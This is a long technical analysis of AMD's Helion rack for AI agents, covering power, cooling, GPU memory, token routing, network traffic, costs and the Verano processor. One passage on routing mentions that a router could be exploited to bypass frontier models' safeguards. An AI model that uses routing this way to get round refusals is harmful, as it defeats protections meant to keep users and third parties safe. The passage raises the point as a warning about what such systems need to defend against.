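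Air carries much less heat for its volume. To remove 60 kilowatts with air that warms by 15°C, fans would need to move about 3,300 litres per second. Spread over the whole front of the cabinet, this is a wind of about 2.6 metres per second, and it would be faster inside, where the equipment blocks most of the space. Doubling the heat to 120 kilowatts would double the required airflow. The power a fan needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so the same fans would use about eight times as much electricity, which is a good reason to limit an air-cooled rack to a much lower power.

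A liquid-cooled rack may still need air cooling. In Helios, the coolant reaches almost every part, including the busbar, the metal bar that distributes electricity to the trays. A manufacturer of Helion racks might choose a cheaper design with cold plates only on the processors. If the processors produce 70% of the heat, the remaining 36 kilowatts would still go into the room's air. A customer should ask how much of the 120 kilowatts the liquid removes.

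### Can an existing data center take one?

Few existing server rooms could take a full rack without new wiring and cooling. Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026) describes a 246-kilowatt Helios rack as roughly 20 times as dense as a conventional enterprise rack, which puts the conventional rack at about 12 kilowatts. Individual sites vary a lot, but by this rough figure the air-cooled Helion would need as much power as five conventional racks and the liquid-cooled one as much as ten.

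A full liquid-cooled Helion rack needs 120 kilowatts, or 5.0 kilowatts per inch of width. A Helios rack needs 246 kilowatts but is twice as wide, so it needs about 5.1 per inch. A row of full Helion racks would therefore be about as demanding for the people who run the building as a row of Helios racks of the same length, even though Helion's smaller cabinet can make it look easier to install. For the full liquid-cooled version, the November numbers support Udinmwen's doubts about traditional data centers.

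Helios distributes electricity inside the rack at 50 volts. At that voltage, a 120-kilowatt Helion would carry 2,400 amperes, compared with 240 for a 12-kilowatt rack. It would need much thicker conductors, because the heat in a given conductor rises with the square of the current. The building would also need larger circuits to the rack and enough backup power to keep it running when the grid fails.

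A customer could avoid most of this by filling only part of the rack. At 940 watts per processor, a 12-kilowatt position can power 12 EPYC 9996 chips, or 3,072 cores, which is still a lot of computing for one company. Based on the coding agents that Choi and colleagues measured, those cores could in principle serve about 14,000 agents at once, with perfect scheduling and enough memory. That is less than a tenth of the number in AMD's headline, and the 12 chips would also fit in six ordinary servers in the cabinets the company already owns.

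Suppose that a company has one megawatt available for its servers, and that every processor takes its 940-watt share whatever rack it is in. The megawatt could supply:

| Arrangement | Racks | Processors | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liquid-cooled Helion, 120 kW | 8 | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| Half-full air-cooled Helion, 60 kW | 16 | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| Conventional racks, 12 kW | 83 | 996 | 254,976 |

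The number of cores hardly changes across the three cases because electricity sets the limit in each. Liquid cooling would help somewhat by saving fan power, which the table doesn't include. The dense racks mainly save floor space, along with some cabling, so they are much more attractive to an operator that is short of room or planning a new building than to a company with a half-empty server room and no spare power.

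Some existing buildings can take very dense racks after a conversion. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical and cooling equipment, worked with AMD on a facility design for Helios and evaluated it for new and existing sites. The design supports 10.4 megawatts of computing equipment in a new building and 6.2 megawatts in a converted one. Both versions rely on chilled water and liquid cooling. A similar conversion could presumably accommodate Helion, but the customer would have to pay for new infrastructure. Fierce Network reports that some enterprises can't rebuild their sites for liquid-cooled racks.

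AMD's claim that customers can run agents in the infrastructure they already have is stronger for software. Venice uses x86, the instruction set that most data center programs already run on. According to AMD's white paper, the services around an agent, such as databases, login systems and monitoring tools, often run as existing Linux programs. Moving them to a chip with another instruction set can mean changing, recompiling and retesting them. Companies that already use x86 servers avoid this work with Helion.

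How much that saves depends on the company. Old in-house software with long support contracts can be expensive to move. Agents often write code in Python, which runs on many kinds of processor, including Arm chips such as Nvidia's Grace. The x86 advantage therefore applies more to the business systems an agent connects to than to its sandboxes. A company can also keep those systems on their current servers and run the sandboxes elsewhere, but that adds network traffic.

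AMD designed the CPU-only rack for hyperscalers, which usually plan their own buildings and so can prepare for 120 kilowatts per cabinet. The promise about existing infrastructure matters more to ordinary companies, and AMD's rack for them also contains GPUs.

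## What is inside the all-in-one rack for companies?

The all-in-one rack holds three kinds of server node: EPYC CPU nodes, GPU nodes with Instinct MI350P cards, and general-purpose nodes. Suppose a customer complains that an invoice is wrong and a company's agent has to check it. The agent's harness runs on a CPU node and sends the complaint to a model on a GPU node. The model writes a database query, and the finance system, on a general-purpose node, returns the contract and the invoice. The model then writes a short program to recalculate the total, a sandbox on a CPU node runs it, and the finance system issues a credit note.

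The general-purpose nodes run software that companies already had before agents, so they are easy to overlook. AMD's *Agentic AI Isn’t One Workload. It’s an End-to-End Workflow* (2026) warns that use of databases, customer records and login systems can grow quickly once employees build their own agents. A company that keeps these systems on its current servers may need to add capacity.

AMD hasn't said how many nodes of each kind the rack contains. A server can hold up to eight MI350P cards, so the maximum of 16 would fill two servers. Each server also needs a host CPU, and Converge Digest reports that AMD has a fast 96-core Venice chip for this. Udinmwen's headline combines this rack's 74 petaflops with the CPU-only rack's 32,768 cores, as if one rack offered both.

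### The MI350P card

The MI350P is a GPU on a card that plugs into a standard PCIe slot, so it fits ordinary air-cooled servers. According to AMD's product brochure, each card has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which it can read at 4 terabytes per second. The card draws up to 600 watts, or 450 if the owner sets a lower limit. Without counting any CPUs, sixteen cards at full power need 9.6 kilowatts, which is most of what a conventional rack supplies.

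The card's speed depends on how many bits each number takes up. Its fastest formats are MXFP4 and MXFP6, with four and six bits per number. Both save space by giving each block of 32 numbers a shared scale factor. AMD lists a peak of 4,600 teraflops for either, and 16 × 4.6 = 73.6 petaflops, which explains the 74 in the headline. (The brochure also gives 4,600 for ordinary eight-bit numbers with "sparsity", a shortcut that works only if enough of the model's parameters are zero.)

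Real programs don't reach the peak. AMD itself estimates 2,299 teraflops in MXFP4, half the headline speed, and StorageReview lists delivered speeds for the other formats:

| Format | Peak per card (teraflops) | Delivered per card (teraflops) | Peak, 16 cards (petaflops) | Delivered, 16 cards (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 4,600 | 2,299 | 73.6 | 36.8 |
| MXFP6 | 4,600 | 1,804 | 73.6 | 28.9 |
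| FP8 | 2,300 | 1,529 | 36.8 | 24.5 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 1,150 | 713 | 18.4 | 11.4 |

A company that runs its models in eight-bit form can therefore expect about a third of the advertised peak of 74 petaflops. That peak is 2.5% of a Helios rack's peak.

### Which models fit?

Sixteen cards with 144 gigabytes of GPU memory each have 2,304 gigabytes in total. At eight bits, a model's parameters take roughly one gigabyte per billion. In MXFP4 they take about 0.53 gigabytes per billion, because the shared scale factors bring the average to 4.25 bits per parameter.

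AMD said at the July launch that one card supports models of up to 260 billion parameters, Fierce Network reported. In MXFP4, a model of that size fills about 138 of the card's 144 gigabytes. The remaining six gigabytes have to hold the model's working memory for every conversation, so the card could load the model but serve very few agents.

The working memory an agent needs depends on the model's design and the length of the conversation. If each token takes 100 kilobytes and each agent uses 50,000 tokens, an agent needs 5 gigabytes. The table applies this figure to three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which AMD used in its Helios forecast, has about a trillion.

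| Model and precision | Size | Cards per copy | Copies in the rack | Memory left | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 4-bit | 65 GB | 1 | 16 | 1,264 GB | 240 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 8-bit | 122 GB | 2 | 8 | 1,328 GB | 264 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 8-bit | 671 GB | 8 | 2 | 962 GB | 192 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 4-bit | 531 GB | 8 | 2 | 1,242 GB | 248 |

The real numbers would be somewhat lower because the software that runs the model also needs memory. Models also differ several-fold in how much they store per token. Longer conversations have a larger effect. AMD (2026) published a setup for Qwen3.5-122B that allows 262,144 tokens per conversation. At that length, each agent would need 26 gigabytes, and two cards with the eight-bit version could serve six agents instead of 33.

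Newer and larger models stored at four bits per parameter can have up to about 2.2 trillion parameters in an eight-card server and 4.3 trillion across the whole rack. A model at either limit would leave no memory for conversations.

The local agents need few CPU cores. At the rates Choi and colleagues measured, one 256-core Venice chip could run the tools of about 250 agents, even if they all searched documents. A rack with many CPU nodes makes sense only if the company also uses those nodes for other software, or for agents whose models run in the cloud. Those agents need local cores but no local GPU memory.

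### What the links between cards limit

Each card connects to the rest of its server at 128 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, or about a thirtieth of the speed at which it reads its own memory. The MI350P has no separate fast link to other GPUs. StorageReview's table lists that kind of link as "not supported".

This matters little when a model fits on one card, because each card can serve its own agents. When several cards share a model, the usual way to speed up a single reply is to split every layer among them. The cards must then combine their results about twice per layer. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens and a model that represents each token with 7,000 two-byte numbers, each exchange involves about 450 megabytes, which takes 7 milliseconds at 64 gigabytes per second in one direction. With 60 layers, the exchanges would take at least 0.8 seconds in total, while the arithmetic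 on eight cards would take a few tenths of a second at most, so the GPUs would spend much of their time waiting for data.

An operator can avoid most of this traffic by giving each card a different group of layers, so that data passes from card to card only seven times. This keeps all the cards busy if there are many requests, but a single request gets no faster. Splitting one copy of a model between two servers also adds a network connection. The rack is therefore best at running several copies of mid-sized models. It can hold a trillion-parameter model, but replies would take longer than on GPUs with fast direct links.

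### How a token router works

Helion's design includes a token router, which sends each request from an agent either to an open model in the rack or to a frontier model in the cloud. 李 adds that it works with different inference back ends, meaning the software and hardware that run the models. AMD has not named the router software or said how it chooses between models, whether it treats an agent's requests as related, or how much its choices reduce quality.

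AMD has, however, described an open-source program of this kind, vLLM Semantic Router, which its engineers helped to deploy on AMD GPUs. Helion may use something similar, though AMD hasn't said so. The router handles a request in this order:

1. The agent's harness sends its request to one address and asks for a model called "auto".
2. The router looks for signals in the text, such as its language, length, subject and difficulty. Some signals come from keyword rules and others from small models.
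3. Rules combine the signals into a decision. A request with personal data might have to stay in the rack, while a difficult proof might go to a stronger model.
4. The router forwards the request to the chosen model and returns the reply to the harness.
5. It records which signals and which rule led to the choice, so that an administrator can check it later.

AMD's demonstration has 23 such decisions, but several of the "models" behind them are names for the same Qwen model, and AMD deliberately exaggerated the prices to make the savings visible. The demonstration therefore shows that the rules work, but not how much money they save. Spectro Cloud (2026) sells a router, validated on AMD's GPUs, that also routes by each user's quota and how busy the local GPUs are.

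Routing is harder for agents than for single questions. A message like "fix the failing case" looks easy but may depend on an hour of earlier work. If the router switches models, the new one must process the entire conversation, because it can't use the old one's working memory. And once an agent has read a customer's file, its later requests usually include that file, so a router that judges only the newest message could send private data to the cloud.

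vLLM's *Session-Aware Agentic Routing* (2026) describes a version of the program that remembers which model a session is using. It doesn't switch while a model is waiting for the result of a tool, but it can choose again after a long pause or a change of task. Its developers simulated 21,600 turns:

| Routing policy | Switches | Unsafe switches | Estimated cost saved | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
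| Choose again at every turn | 9,709 | 3,836 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Nearly always keep the first model | 340 | 0 | 98.7% | −0.143 |
| Session-aware | 2,011 | 0 | 78.7% | −0.045 |

The savings look very large because the baseline is a router that keeps switching models, which adds the cost of processing long conversations again. They don't show how much a company would save compared with sending everything to a frontier model. The developers also sent 2,896 live requests through AMD GPUs, and no session lost its continuity. In the main test, the router added at most about 6 milliseconds to 95% of requests, a delay that an agent's user wouldn't notice.

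### How much does routing save?

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculates what a router could achieve if it always correctly predicted which model would do best on a question. On average, it could save 85% while matching the quality of the best single model. If it aimed for quality instead, it would make 54% fewer errors than that model. Real routers can only estimate which model will do best, so these figures are upper limits.

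RouteLLM, a well-known router from 2024, chose between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) summarises its results at a setting that recovers half of the quality gap between the two models. On open-ended conversation, it cut costs by a factor of 3.66, or 73%, and kept about 95% of GPT-4's score. On school mathematics, it saved only 33% and kept 87% of the score. On a broad multiple-choice test, it saved 29%. Both models are now old, but a company still can't assume that the saving on one kind of work will apply to another.

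AMD tested routing on its own staff's requests by moving some of them from frontier models in the cloud to open models on MI350P cards. Its token bill fell by 43%, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD targets tokenomics challenge as enterprise AI deployments scale beyond experimentation* (2026). John Hampton, an AMD sales executive, also said that responses came 2.9 times as fast, though Fierce Network reports that the speed gain applied only to requests that ran locally. AMD gave no measure of quality, and a token bill presumably leaves out the price of the GPUs, so the company's total saving was probably smaller. Spectro Cloud, which sells the product, claims savings of up to 70% "depending on workload mix".

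For coding agents, tests can catch some of the router's mistakes. Suppose a local attempt costs a tenth as much as a frontier attempt and fails 30% of the time. If the agent tries locally first and repeats only the failures in the cloud, the average cost is 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 times that of a frontier attempt, a saving of 60%. This works only if the tests find the failures. No such test exists for a legal summary, so a mistake in one may harm the company much later.

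A router also creates a new way to misuse models. *SWE-Router* (2026), which uses an agent's partial work on a software task to choose which model finishes it, warns that someone could exploit routing to bypass frontier models with strong safeguards. A company that relies on a cloud model's refusals would need its own checks on the local model.

### Which companies need one?

The rack makes the most sense for a company whose agents work all day, mostly on tasks that a mid-sized open model does well, and use data that the company can't or won't send outside. A bank that processes loan documents might be one example. The bank would also need enough other work for the CPU nodes, such as running databases whose current servers are overdue for replacement.

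Heavy use matters because the company pays for the hardware whether or not agents are using it. In an interview with theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video channel, AMD's Suresh Andani said early customers had recovered their costs in as little as six months while processing a billion tokens a day. AMD sponsored the channel's coverage, and the payback time depends largely on what those tokens would have cost in the cloud. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, they would cost $1,000 a day, and a 43% saving would come to about $78,000 in six months. That is unlikely to cover the cost of a rack with 16 GPUs. At $10 per million, the saving would be about $780,000, which might be enough.

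Many companies could start with one server containing eight MI350P cards. The cards have 1,152 gigabytes of memory, enough for one copy of any model in the table above, and the server can use CPUs and databases the company already has. For larger models, AMD's Instinct Coder may be a better choice than the rack. StorageReview describes it as a single server with eight MI325X GPUs, two 64-core CPUs and a router that tries local models first. The GPUs have fast direct links and 256 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 2 terabytes, nearly as much as the full Helion rack. The 128 CPU cores would also be enough to run the tools of several hundred coding agents. The server needs a lot of electricity for one machine, with power supplies that can deliver 15.75 kilowatts even if half of them fail.

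Cloud services remain the simplest option for small or irregular use, since a company pays nothing when its agents are idle. They are also the only way to use most frontier models. Even Andani told SiliconANGLE (2026) that frontier models have served companies well when they need the deepest context or many simultaneous requests. A company whose agents mostly need such models would leave the rack's GPUs idle, even with a good router.

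## Does separating agent execution from GPU inference pay off?

An operator can run an agent's tools on the host CPU, which shares a server with the GPUs and already schedules their work. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* describes chatbot systems with one host CPU for every four to eight GPUs. The operator can instead run the tools on a separate rack of CPUs, such as the CPU-only Helion rack, that calls GPU racks over the network.

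Gartner's Kanishka Chauhan sees in Helion an existing division of work between kinds of chip, which doesn't settle how far apart the chips should be. Charlie Dai, principal analyst at Forrester, told Thomas that separating agent execution from inference would benefit data centers. According to the summary at the top of Thomas's article, separation could make better use of accelerators, but network demands may complicate deployment and reduce the savings. The summary attributes both points to analysts in general and gives no figures.

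### What could an operator gain?

Moving agents' tools to another rack helps the GPUs only when the host CPUs can't keep up. The usual argument for the move is that GPUs wait less. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes it from an interview that AMD sponsored: unless tools run on CPUs, "your very expensive GPUs are sitting idle". That is a reason to run tools on CPUs, but the host CPUs could run them. A GPU can also process other agents' requests while one agent's tool runs.

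That can happen in an older server. Suppose eight GPUs share a 64-core host CPU and each GPU holds 32 conversations, or 256 coding agents in total. At the rate Choi and colleagues measured, the agents' tools would keep 56 cores busy on average, leaving only eight for bursts and the host's own work. Suppose also that tools normally take 40% of an agent's time, so the model is working on about 19 of each GPU's 32 conversations. Raj and colleagues saw tools take at least 1.5 times as long when they doubled the load. If overload slowed the tools by that minimum, the model would be working on only 16 conversations per GPU. A GPU that needs 24 active conversations to run at full speed would drop from 80% use to 67%, and a rack with enough free cores would recover those 13 points.

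A shared CPU rack also needs fewer spare cores. On average, about 102 of those 256 agents are running tools at once. To cover nearly all the peaks, their server needs room for about 126, which is 23% above the average. If 25,600 agents share one pool, the peaks largely cancel out and 2.3% spare capacity is enough. This assumes the agents work independently. If thousands of employees start their agents at nine o'clock, the pool needs much more room. Tool calls in the production trace that Park and colleagues analysed varied in length by several orders of magnitude, so the load on a single server can also be more uneven than this example suggests.

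With separate racks, an operator can buy each kind of chip when it needs more of it. Faster GPUs make agents call their tools more often, and the operator can then add CPUs without changing the GPU servers. Some projects also need a ratio of CPUs to GPUs that GPU servers can't easily provide. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a system for training a model to use desktop software, with room for 1,120 desktop sessions on 70 CPU hosts. It has 32 GPUs, eight to run the model for the desktops and 24 for training. If those GPUs were in four ordinary servers, each server would also have to run 280 desktops, which would take far more CPUs than it contains. A service for customers would have different proportions.

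Separation also improves security because it keeps code that a model has just written away from the machines that hold the model's parameters.

### Why is it harder to run?

Two racks can fail separately. Suppose the harness runs beside the GPUs and loses its connection to the CPU rack just after an agent has issued a refund. The harness has no confirmation that the refund went through, and if it retries, the customer may be refunded twice. Running the harness in the CPU rack, next to the tools, is safer because if a reply from the model gets lost, the harness can resend the request.

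Separation also makes faults harder to find. When an agent is slow, the cause could be the model, the tool or the network between them, and each has its own logs. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a training system that runs its agents on a separate cluster from its GPUs. Its control software gives each agent run an identifier that links the model requests, events and logs into one record. The software also makes control operations safe to repeat. A large operator can spread the cost of building such software over thousands of servers, while a small company would have to buy it or do without.

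On the other hand, a crash in one rack doesn't have to destroy the work in the other. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between data that a system can rebuild and data that it must not lose. The KV cache, the model's working memory for a conversation, is in the first group because the GPU can process the conversation again. The files an agent has changed in its sandbox are in the second. If a GPU server fails, an agent whose sandbox is in another rack loses some time but keeps its work.

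### How much traffic do agents create?

A token is about four characters of English text, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. Other data can be much larger. The table assumes a 100 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) connection, well below the speed of the newest network cards. The size of the sandbox image (the files needed to start a sandbox) is illustrative, and the last three figures come from Chang and colleagues.

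| Data | Size | Time at 100 Gbps | Must it travel between the CPU and GPU racks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 100,000 tokens | 0.4 MB | 0.03 ms | Yes |
| Sandbox image | 2 GB | 160 ms | No |
| Text sent back and forth in a desktop session | 10 MB | 0.8 ms | Yes |
| Document vectors for one research request | 20 MB | 1.6 ms | Depends on where the embedding model runs |
| KV cache of a long coding session | 11 GB | 880 ms | No, unless the operator stores it in the CPU rack |

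The text takes little bandwidth, even for a full Helion rack. With perfect scheduling and enough memory, 32,768 cores could run the tools of about 149,000 coding agents at the rate Choi and colleagues measured. In the developer requests that Zhu and colleagues studied, agents called the model about every 29 seconds, so 149,000 agents would make about 5,100 calls per second. If the harness resends a conversation of 100,000 tokens with every call, the agents would send about 16 Gbps, roughly a sixth of what one 100-gigabit connection can carry.

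*Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) also supports this, with measurements of teams of up to 30 agents using 16 open models on an Nvidia H100. Sending text between agents used less than 0.25% of the workflow's energy. Reading the extra text used more energy than sending it, because each agent's model had to process what the others had written.

Moving the KV cache could overwhelm the network. If the same 5,100 calls per second each moved an 11-gigabyte cache in one direction, they would need about 450 terabits per second (Tbps). An operator should therefore keep the caches near the GPUs, especially because agents reuse them constantly. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that more than 95% of cache lookups in its coding benchmark succeeded. For caches that don't fit in GPU memory, vLLM (2026) describes a pool of storage that several inference engines share. Such a pool creates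 heavy traffic, but the traffic can stay among the GPU servers.

Some companies also split inference between two machines, one that processes the prompt and one that generates the reply. The KV cache then has to be sent between them, as *HAWK* (2026) explains. Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, found up to 75% more throughput from this split in simulation. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras Launches Disaggregated Inference*, reports five times as many tokens per megawatt from a production system that combines AMD GPUs with chips that Cerebras makes and sells. These gains come from matching chips to the two stages of inference, so they aren't evidence for moving an agent's tools to a CPU rack.

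The network objection is strongest for document retrieval. Chang and colleagues put the language model, the embedding model and the database of a retrieval system on separate machines. An embedding model turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that the database can find similar passages. With ten requests at a time, the network accounted for 67.5% of the total time. Putting the embedding model and the database on the same server made the system 2.8 times as fast under low load and 4.5 times as fast under high load.

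The heavy traffic was thus between the embedding model and the database, and the large language model could stay elsewhere. A Helion operator could run a small embedding model on the CPUs, next to the database, or put a few GPUs in the same rack. Either would avoid sending every document to a distant GPU rack for embedding and bringing all the vectors back. A faster network would help, but the servers would still spend CPU time packing and unpacking the data.

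Sandbox images and project files can also create a lot of traffic, but they have to travel from storage to whichever CPU runs the sandbox, even if that is a host CPU. An estimate of the traffic that separation adds should therefore exclude them.

### How much does the network slow an agent down?

A round trip between two racks in the same building might take half a millisecond, including the network software, but the model takes far longer to write a reply. Chang and colleagues measured 21 tokens per second from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 51 from the smaller V4-Flash when each served a single request. The median reply in the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied was 214 tokens, which would take V4-Pro about 10 seconds and V4-Flash about 4. The round trip would add about 0.01% to the V4-Flash time. Even if a model wrote 1,000 tokens per second, it would add only 0.2%.

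Network delay stays small even when an agent makes many calls. Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026) reports on a study by Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin in which one workload grew into 580 model calls and 552 tool calls. At half a millisecond per call, the network would add 0.3 seconds in total to the model calls. If those calls ran one after another and V4-Flash took 4 seconds to reply to each, the model would take about 40 minutes. With the GPUs 1,000 kilometres away, each round trip would take roughly 10 milliseconds, or 6 seconds for the whole job.

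Claude Code and Codex commonly run tools on a developer's own computer while the model runs in a distant data center. Developers accept this arrangement even though the public internet is slower and less predictable than a link between two racks.

These times are for a network with spare capacity. When links fill up, data queues and the delay can grow many times over, which may be part of what happened in the retrieval test. An operator can reduce the risk by reserving part of the network for model requests. *Mage-VL-Cowork* uses separate channels for control messages, model requests and bulk data, so a large file transfer is less likely to delay a short request.

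Poor handling of the KV cache costs agents much more time than the network does. In a test that *SAGA* (2026) reports, agents spent 38% of their total time rebuilding caches that the system had discarded while tools were running. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem in a production coding service that deleted caches after five minutes without use. They estimated that the deletions accounted for 31.5% of the cost of the sessions, based on published model prices. Separation doesn't solve this. It does free the host's ordinary memory for caches, but usually not much of it, because the median sandbox peaked at only 0.8 gigabytes. (One reached 28 gigabytes while compiling and testing software.)

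### What does the 102 Tbps figure mean?

AMD lists network bandwidth of up to 102 Tbps for Helion. Thomas notes that AMD hasn't said how it calculated the figure, and that the bandwidth is planned and nobody has demonstrated it in a customer's data center. Two explanations fit the figure, but both are inferences.

AMD may have added up the network connections of all the processors. A full CPU-only rack has 128 processors, and 128 × 800 Gbps = 102.4 Tbps. AMD makes an 800 Gbps network card called Vulcano, which it lists as part of Helios. If AMD did calculate it this way, each core's share would be about 3.1 Gbps.

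The figure could also be the capacity of one switch chip. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, one of the fastest available, handles 102.4 Tbps, and Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* mentions it as a partner for Vulcano cards. The chip supports 128 ports at 800 Gbps each. If every processor used one, none would remain for connections to the GPU racks, so a rack with only one of these chips would need slower links to its processors. An even split would provide about 51 Tbps each to the processors and the rest of the data center.

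A buyer should ask AMD which explanation is right, because the bandwidth out of the rack could differ by a factor of two or more. The difference hardly matters for model requests, since even 51 Tbps is more than 3,000 times the 16 Gbps of text that a full rack of coding agents would send. Storage traffic could be far larger than that text. If each of the 149,000 agents fetched a new 2-gigabyte sandbox image for every request from its user, the images alone would need about 9 Tbps. Keeping copies of common images on drives in the rack would remove most of that traffic.

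The analysts' warning could come true if a customer buys the maximum bandwidth for agents that mostly exchange text. If each 800 Gbps connection cost $3,000, a made-up price that includes the card, the cable and a share of the switch, 128 connections would cost $384,000. Many customers could choose slower, cheaper connections.

### How much more must the GPUs do to cover the cost?

The extra spending pays for itself when the GPUs do enough additional work:

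rise in GPU use needed = current GPU use × added cost ÷ cost of the GPU server

All prices in this example are made up. The overloaded server from above, with 256 agents and GPUs at 67% use, costs $400,000. A 256-core processor costs $12,000, and memory costs $10 per gigabyte. The operator moves the tools to a Helion rack and reserves 1.5 threads and 12 gigabytes of memory for each agent, as in *Beyond Energy*. A full rack could then hold about 43,700 agents, enough for 171 such GPU servers, so each server's share of the $384,000 network is about $2,250.

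| Item | Added cost per GPU server | Rise in GPU use needed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | $2,250 | 0.4 points |
| Processors | $9,000 | 1.5 points |
| Memory | $30,700 | 5.1 points |
| Total | $42,000 | 7.0 points |

Separating agent execution from GPU inference pays off in this example because it raises GPU use by 13 percentage points. The additional GPU work is worth about $80,000. After paying for processors and memory, the operator would have about $40,000 left for the network, or 18 times its estimated cost, so the separation would pay off even with a much more expensive network. Memory affects the result far more, and an operator would save more by packing sandboxes more tightly than by finding cheaper switches.

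Separating agent execution from GPU inference is harder to justify when the rack is half-empty. If the Helion rack served only 17 GPU servers, each server's share of the network cost would be about $22,600. The processors and memory would also cost more per GPU server if the operator had bought a full rack of them.

Staff costs per server rise even faster at small scale. If running the two racks as one system takes one more engineer at $200,000 a year, a company with 171 GPU servers would pay about $1,200 a year for each. A company with two would pay $100,000 for each, which is more than the extra GPU work is worth. This kind of separation therefore suits hyperscalers much better than ordinary companies, for which AMD offers the all-in-one rack.

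The largest uncertainty is the gain in GPU use. If the host CPUs were already keeping up, moving the tools would add costs without improving anything. The GPUs may also be idle for other reasons, such as too few users or too little memory for conversations.

### Could the host CPUs do the work instead?

Before buying another rack, an operator should check whether the host CPUs it has already paid for have spare capacity. The Microsoft and Texas researchers found that host CPUs were often mostly idle, with sharp bursts of activity when tools ran. They propose a server design called Agora in a paper that *Ready Cohorts* (2026) attributes to Yang and colleagues. Agora groups the host's cores by role and lets other programs use idle cores until agents need them. It also places more agents on each GPU than the GPU's memory can hold, and loads the next agent's data in advance.

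In the team's tests, Agora raised host CPU use by about 30%, freed roughly a third of the GPUs, and made the models produce text 82% faster. Some of the gain comes from better use of GPU memory, which an operator with separate CPU racks could also adopt. The results still weaken the case for separation, because they show that better scheduling can recover a lot of idle capacity without another rack.

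Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told Network World that tools took at least as long as inference in more than 27% of requests. Inference took longer in the rest. He advises companies to "procure the workflow, not the box", meaning they should measure how their agents use each kind of chip before choosing hardware.

Sharing machines also has drawbacks. *AgentWeave* (2026) considers a layout that puts every part of an agent on every device, which avoids idle gaps because each device can always work on whatever comes next. But in a document-retrieval agent, some requests took more than 20 times as long as others, and short requests got stuck behind long ones. Bursts of tool use can also delay the GPUs, which is consistent with AMD's advice to plan separate CPUs for sandboxes and GPU hosts.

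Newer GPU racks have more CPU capacity to share. A Helios rack with the largest Venice chips has 64 CPU cores for each GPU. If half of those cores are available for tools, they can run about 145 coding agents or 37 retrieval agents per GPU, again at the rates Choi and colleagues measured. If the model takes up half of a GPU's 432 gigabytes and each conversation needs 5 gigabytes, the GPU can hold 43 conversations. The host CPUs could then support that many coding agents with ample capacity to spare, but not that many retrieval agents.

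With 96-core host CPUs, the limits drop to about 55 coding agents and 14 retrieval agents per GPU. Coding agents would still fit, with little room for bursts, but retrieval agents would need about three times as many cores as the hosts could spare. A Helios customer whose agents mainly write code may therefore not need a Helion rack at first. A customer whose agents search large document collections probably would need one, and should put the embedding model in the same rack as the database.

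## What is the Verano processor, and how does it relate to Helion?

Verano, or the EPYC 9006 LP, will be the host CPU in AMD's next GPU rack, where it is mainly meant to keep GPUs supplied with data. It is AMD's first server processor with LPDDR, a low-power memory best known from phones and laptops. *AMD 차세대 서버 CPU에 LPDDR5X…저전력 D램 수요 확대* (박, 2026) reported that Lisa Su first showed the chip publicly in the October keynote. She presented it alongside Helion, but the Helion that AMD announced uses a different processor, Venice.

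### Phone memory in a server

Most servers use DDR5 memory. Verano uses LPDDR5X, which runs at lower voltages and needs less power whether busy or idle, according to AMD's *A Look Ahead* (2026). The energy needed to switch a signal rises with roughly the square of the voltage, so even a small reduction in voltage helps. ServerNews' *Процессоры EPYC Verano 9006 LP для суперчипов AMD выйдут в следующем году* (2026) reports that AMD estimates the power saving at 30–40% compared with DDR5 modules of similar bandwidth.

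In a GPU rack, that saves little electricity. If the DDR5 modules for one CPU take 160 watts, as assumed earlier for Venice, LPDDR5X would save 48 to 64 watts per CPU. In a rack with 18 CPUs, such as Helios, the total would be about 1 kilowatt, less than half a percent of the 246 kilowatts the rack needs. A full Helion rack has 128 processors, so it would save 6 to 8 kilowatts out of 120, or 5–7%. On power alone, low-power memory would therefore help Helion more than it would help the GPU racks that Verano is meant for.

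Saving space is another reason to use it. Phone makers solder LPDDR chips straight onto the circuit board, but in a server, one faulty chip could then mean replacing the board. SOCAMM2 puts the chips on a small module that a technician can replace. It is a standard from JEDEC, the industry body for memory specifications, so buyers can get modules from several manufacturers. The modules also lie flat, which AMD expects to improve airflow or allow simpler cold plates. Nvidia's Vera CPU uses the same kind of module.

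Verano has 24 memory channels to Venice's 16, but only half the total bandwidth. AMD gives Verano's memory speed as 8,533 million transfers per second and its total bandwidth as 0.8 terabytes per second. Those figures agree if each channel moves four bytes per transfer (24 × 8,533 million × 4 bytes = 0.82 terabytes per second), half as many as a DDR5 channel.

Verano also holds less memory than Venice, at most 1.5 terabytes per processor. That would take six of the 256-gigabyte SOCAMM2 modules that Micron has begun shipping, according to *AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch* (Mujtaba, 2026). A Venice processor with sixteen modules of that size would have 4 terabytes.

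LPDDR5X's most serious weakness is error handling. Memory occasionally returns a wrong bit, and a server may have to run for months without a restart. DDR5 server modules correct errors inside each memory chip and again across the whole module, and many have spare chips that can replace a failed one. AMD concedes that SOCAMM2 modules don't yet match this. It warns that they may at first suit only software that copes well with hardware faults, and expects DDR5 to remain the standard for general-purpose servers for years.

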